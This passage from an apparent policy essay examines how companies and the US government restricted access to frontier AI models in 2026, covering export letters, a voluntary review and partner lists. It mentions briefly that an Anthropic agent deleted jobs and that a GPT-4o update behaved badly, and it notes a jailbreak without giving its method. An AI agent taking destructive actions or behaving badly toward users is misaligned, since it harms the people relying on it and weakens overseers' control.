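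Such caution may be justified, but the people who rely on that company's software bear the consequences. Publishing these factors improved on April's selection, when outsiders could see who had been admitted but not how to qualify. Anthropic also publishes what evidence each tier requires, but not how much weight it gives each factor. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, which helps someone who forgot a document but is much less useful to someone who thinks the decision was wrong, because Anthropic also decides the new application.

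In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, rather than AI companies, publish the criteria for each level of access and the evidence that applicants need. An international standards organisation would do the same across borders. Toh and Jain consider company rules fast but unverified, and legal thresholds authoritative but slow and crude. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large projects like Glasswing.

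An independent body would struggle to judge thousands of applications as quickly as the companies do, and during a six-month head start a slow decision can be as bad as a refusal. Companies could keep making the first decision under published rules, with an outside reviewer hearing appeals. The reviewer would need to see the company's reasons, including any that the company can't publish without helping impostors. Appeals would be most valuable to applicants who compete with the company or one of its partners, since they have the most reason to doubt that the company judged them fairly.

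## Government control of access and the costs of restriction

Until June 2026, American AI companies mostly decided who could use their new models. Over the next two months, the US government shut off two of Anthropic's models, asked OpenAI to limit the release of one of its own and, by some accounts, began choosing who would get access.

### A voluntary review

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, partly from classified tests, which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners",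 and can work with officials to select those partners.

The public may wait considerably longer than 30 days, because that period comes before the partner stage, according to the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Trump called off a signing event in May because he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

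The order rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model. It also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a company that officials keep off a partner list can't use the order to sue. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order doesn't specify what happens to a developer that declines to take part, which leaves agencies room to create incentives.

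### Two models taken offline

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company an "is informed" letter. Such a letter immediately requires one company to get a licence for a particular export. This one covered any use of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

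In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter contained no details of the security concern. It believed the cause was a narrow jailbreak that had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. But David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called the jailbreak much more serious. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) relays Sacks's account that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

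Commerce undersecretary Kessler told lawmakers that the order was based on the government's own risk evaluation, S&P Global reported. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University who had reviewed an analysis of the research behind the dispute, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order. He also works for an AI security company, but the government's evaluation is a weak answer to his objection because outsiders can't read it.

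On June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The safer version, Fable 5, stayed offline for everyone until July 1, so for a few days the only version available was the one with fewer safeguards. Fortune reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which is a vague test for other developers to prepare for.

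### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. This rule works well for model weights but poorly for chatbots, because chatbot users never receive the weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Commerce's own rules count against treating access to Fable as an export. The department has said that potential access to technology isn't the same as receiving it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities through its answers. The essay counters that people can also reconstruct a program's readable source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules don't count sharing that version with a foreigner inside the country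 as an export. This comparison is not entirely convincing, given how many companies have copied models through their answers. But that copying would justify action against suspected distillers more easily than a ban on every foreigner.

Commerce also made an odd choice of regulation. It cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to people from everywhere. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it. Someone challenged the order in court on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later, without settling whether Commerce could impose them again.

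### A list of about twenty customers

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers on June 26. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government had asked for a limited start and that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with officials. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) says the administration approved the customers, and The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials were approving them one at a time. OpenAI's wording could mean either that it needed the government's permission to give customers access or that it only told the government who had it.

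Quartz (2026) called the result a "government-curated access list" and noted that it went further than the voluntary review in the June order. The agencies had not finished designing that review. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The wider public had access to Sol by August.

On July 17, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use the newest models (republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One source said that future releases to partners would need explicit government approval. A White House official denied this, saying that the government doesn't approve releases and that decisions about their timing and scope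 "rest entirely with the companies".

Part of the disagreement concerned Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House had launched that week. Its stated purpose is to collect reports of software flaws, rank them and coordinate repairs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Gold Eagle*). A CNBC source said that it would also let the White House decide which companies could use new models. The official's denial and the sources' account could both be accurate if AI companies propose names and quietly drop the ones that officials dislike. The government would then influence the list without formally approving it.

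### An unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the document, the tests or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Two days later, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) described a planned exemption for cheap open models. The exemption spares small developers a costly review, but once an exempt model's weights are public, nobody can withdraw them if the model proves dangerous.

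By September, groups from the political left and right were asking the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies had seen it in advance, while open-source developers had mostly been left out. Knowing the rules lets a company design its tests and safeguards to meet them, rather than guess what they require.

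The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports strong demand among companies for "trusted partner" status, which brings early access to new models, but says people outside the administration are confused about how the programme works. A bank that wants to check its software with a new model before criminals get access to it can't prepare a good application without knowing what officials are looking for.

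The framework was still unpublished on October 13. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and asks which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. As of December, Anthropic's rules still provide for reviewing applications to its highest security tier with the US government. Officials therefore have a role in some access decisions, but the public can't tell how large a role the framework gives them in the rest.

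### Law, request and pressure

The government's actions had different legal force, which matters when judging how much choice the companies had.

| Action | Legal force | Known penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 letter to Anthropic | An order, though lawyers question its basis | Criminal and civil penalties |
| Review of up to 30 days | A request under the executive order | None in the order |
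| Limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol | A separate request | None made public |
| Approval of partner lists | Reported by unnamed people and denied by the White House | None made public |

A request can still be hard to refuse, because the government buys a great deal of AI and can investigate a company on security grounds. A legal analysis on Mondaq concludes that taking part in the review may be close to mandatory in practice, partly because refusing could damage a company's reputation. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic turned down an informal request in June and received a binding order. OpenAI got its own request about two weeks later, and it would not have needed a threat to see what might follow a refusal.

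### Why governments want a say

Intelligence agencies know things about attackers that AI companies don't. Suppose the NSA has learned that a foreign group lacks only one skill it needs to disable a type of power station. A model that supplies this skill might look unremarkable in a company's own tests. Officials could spot the danger, but explaining it to the company might reveal how they had learned about the group. This is a good reason for some classified testing, but not for keeping the framework's ordinary procedures secret.

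Companies also don't bear most of the harm that a release can cause. Suppose releasing a model a month early would earn $300 million but carry a 1% chance of enabling attacks that cost other people $50 billion. The expected damage would be $500 million, so society would lose on average. If the company expected to pay only a tenth of any damage, its expected cost would be $50 million, and it would still expect to profit from the early release. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 academic paper, called self-regulation an important first step but argued that governments would need to create standards and make sure companies followed them. It considered licences for frontier models as one option.

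A government can also apply one rule to every company, so a careful developer doesn't lose customers to a careless one. Anthropic was the first company to suffer from the use of such a power, but it still believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### What went wrong with it in 2026

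The events of 2026 didn't meet that standard. Anthropic warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw a model, companies would have to stop releasing new ones, because nobody can yet build perfect safeguards. Commerce might have had a less demanding threshold in mind, but it didn't publish one, so developers couldn't tell how serious a weakness had to be to justify withdrawal. Anthropic also had no settled procedure for disputing the evidence.

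Secret criteria also make it hard to rule out political motives. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order against Anthropic, which was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight." This doesn't prove that officials acted out of hostility, and they later asked OpenAI for restrictions too. But if they had good reasons, applying a published test would have made it easier to answer the suspicion.

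Even a fair review can shorten defenders' head start. Epoch AI estimates that open models are about four months behind, so a 30-day review could cut that head start to three months, because open developers keep working in the meantime. The government can make up for some of the lost time if it uses the month to find flaws and get them fixed. In July, after Moonshot released a model that rivalled the American ones, Sacks himself warned that the United States could lose the AI race if "we bog ourselves down".

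The June order's ban on foreign nationals also shut out allies. Without a licence, it would have applied to staff of the UK AI Security Institute, which had just helped to test Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein points out that the ban could also have kept some of Anthropic's researchers from fixing the weakness that worried the government. A restriction limited to particular countries or uses would have damaged cooperation less, if Anthropic had been able to identify the users it covered.

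OpenAI agreed to the limited preview of GPT-5.6 as a temporary measure, but objected to making such a process the "long-term default". It argued that the process keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, security defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI has a commercial interest in selling to more people, but it doesn't oppose all restrictions. In November it gave GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers. Its objection is stronger against an open-ended system in which officials pick the customers than against a short review of a model with unusual abilities.

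### The dangers of narrow access

Some critics argue that keeping a model from the public creates its own dangers, whether a company or a government restricts it. They point out that the developer usually keeps using the model. Its staff and agents may use it to write software, run experiments or build the next model, and people outside the company see little of this. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view.

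A few thousand employees are easier to watch than a billion strangers, but that helps more with deliberate misuse than with mistakes or the model's own behaviour. When Anthropic's own agent deleted jobs, the company noticed only because of the damage. Outsiders discovered how badly OpenAI's GPT-4o update behaved, and if only staff had been using it, the discovery would have depended on them.

Restriction also leaves fewer independent researchers able to check what a company says. On June 12, anyone outside Anthropic who was running an experiment on Fable 5 had to stop. An earlier Brookings essay, *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, warned that outsiders could hardly examine closed models and that this concentrated power over AI research. A wider group may also find problems that a small one misses. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) compares this to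 computer security, where people with different expertise find and counter threats.

Researchers can do much research on open models, and a company can give approved researchers access to a restricted one. But results from an open model may not apply to a stronger closed model, and a company that picks its own examiners can avoid difficult ones. *Model Access Should Be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, a 2024 position paper by Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, argues that the effects of different kinds of access are poorly understood. If this is right, anyone who restricts access is partly guessing what will be lost.

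Defenders without access to the model remain exposed to attackers who obtain a similar one. The June executive order tries to address this by directing the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Gold Eagle could also help organisations that don't use a frontier model by getting repairs to them. Both measures still depend on someone at each organisation having time to install the repairs. Gold Eagle's list of unrepaired flaws would also be at least as tempting to thieves as the records that Anthropic keeps of its members' work.

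Finally, narrow access gives a lot of power to whoever controls it. At a discussion of open models recorded in CDT's *Launch of NTIA's Public Consultation Process* (2024), a speaker warned that letting a small group control the most important models could harm competition and weaken security. Competition between developers and open models that catch up within months partly limit this power. These limits matter less if one government chooses the early customers for all the leading companies, because OpenAI might then turn away the same businesses as Anthropic.

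As Shevlane argued, publishing everything wouldn't necessarily remove this danger. It could also spread abilities that nobody can take back. For a model that would help a beginner cause an epidemic, all the drawbacks of narrow access might be acceptable. The critics make a stronger case for taking these drawbacks into account and reducing them than for unrestricted release.

### Rules for imposing and lifting restrictions

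A restriction is easier to justify if it expires by default and can be extended only for a current reason. The June order limits the government's review to 30 days but sets no limit on the partner stage that follows. A rule could, for example, limit that stage to 60 days and require new evidence for each extension. The evidence should include what downloadable models can already do, since a restriction protects little once an open model has the same dangerous ability. Extensions could become routine, so longer restrictions should require stronger evidence.

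Officials or companies could also publish their reasons for restricting access without revealing dangerous details. They could name the ability that worries them, say whether other public models have it, and explain what change would end the restriction. In the dispute over Fable, officials could have disclosed whether the jailbreak revealed any serious flaw that other models couldn't find, without explaining how the jailbreak worked. An independent reviewer could read the rest in a classified annex.

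That reviewer would need technical staff and the power to overturn a decision, and should be independent of both the agency and the developer. In an emergency, the restriction could start at once and the review could follow within, say, two weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to block a model that outside assessment finds unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein thinks Congress has to set the standards and procedure. An executive order can't easily do this, because the president who issued it or a successor can rewrite it.

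The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. The same objection applies to a restriction that the public has to take on trust. A reviewer who can repeat the government's test on the model could judge the restriction much better than one who only reads the government's report.

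These rules would do little about a model that a company never plans to release. Under the June order, the government gets 30 days of access before a planned release to partners, so it may never get access to a model that stays inside the company. A separate duty to report would cover such models. A developer could tell a regulator when an internal model reaches a set level of ability, how many employees and agents use it, which safeguards are off, and what has gone wrong. The public could get a shorter version. These reports would be valuable to spies and would partly rely on the company's honesty, so the regulator would need secure storage and the right to inspect the company's records.
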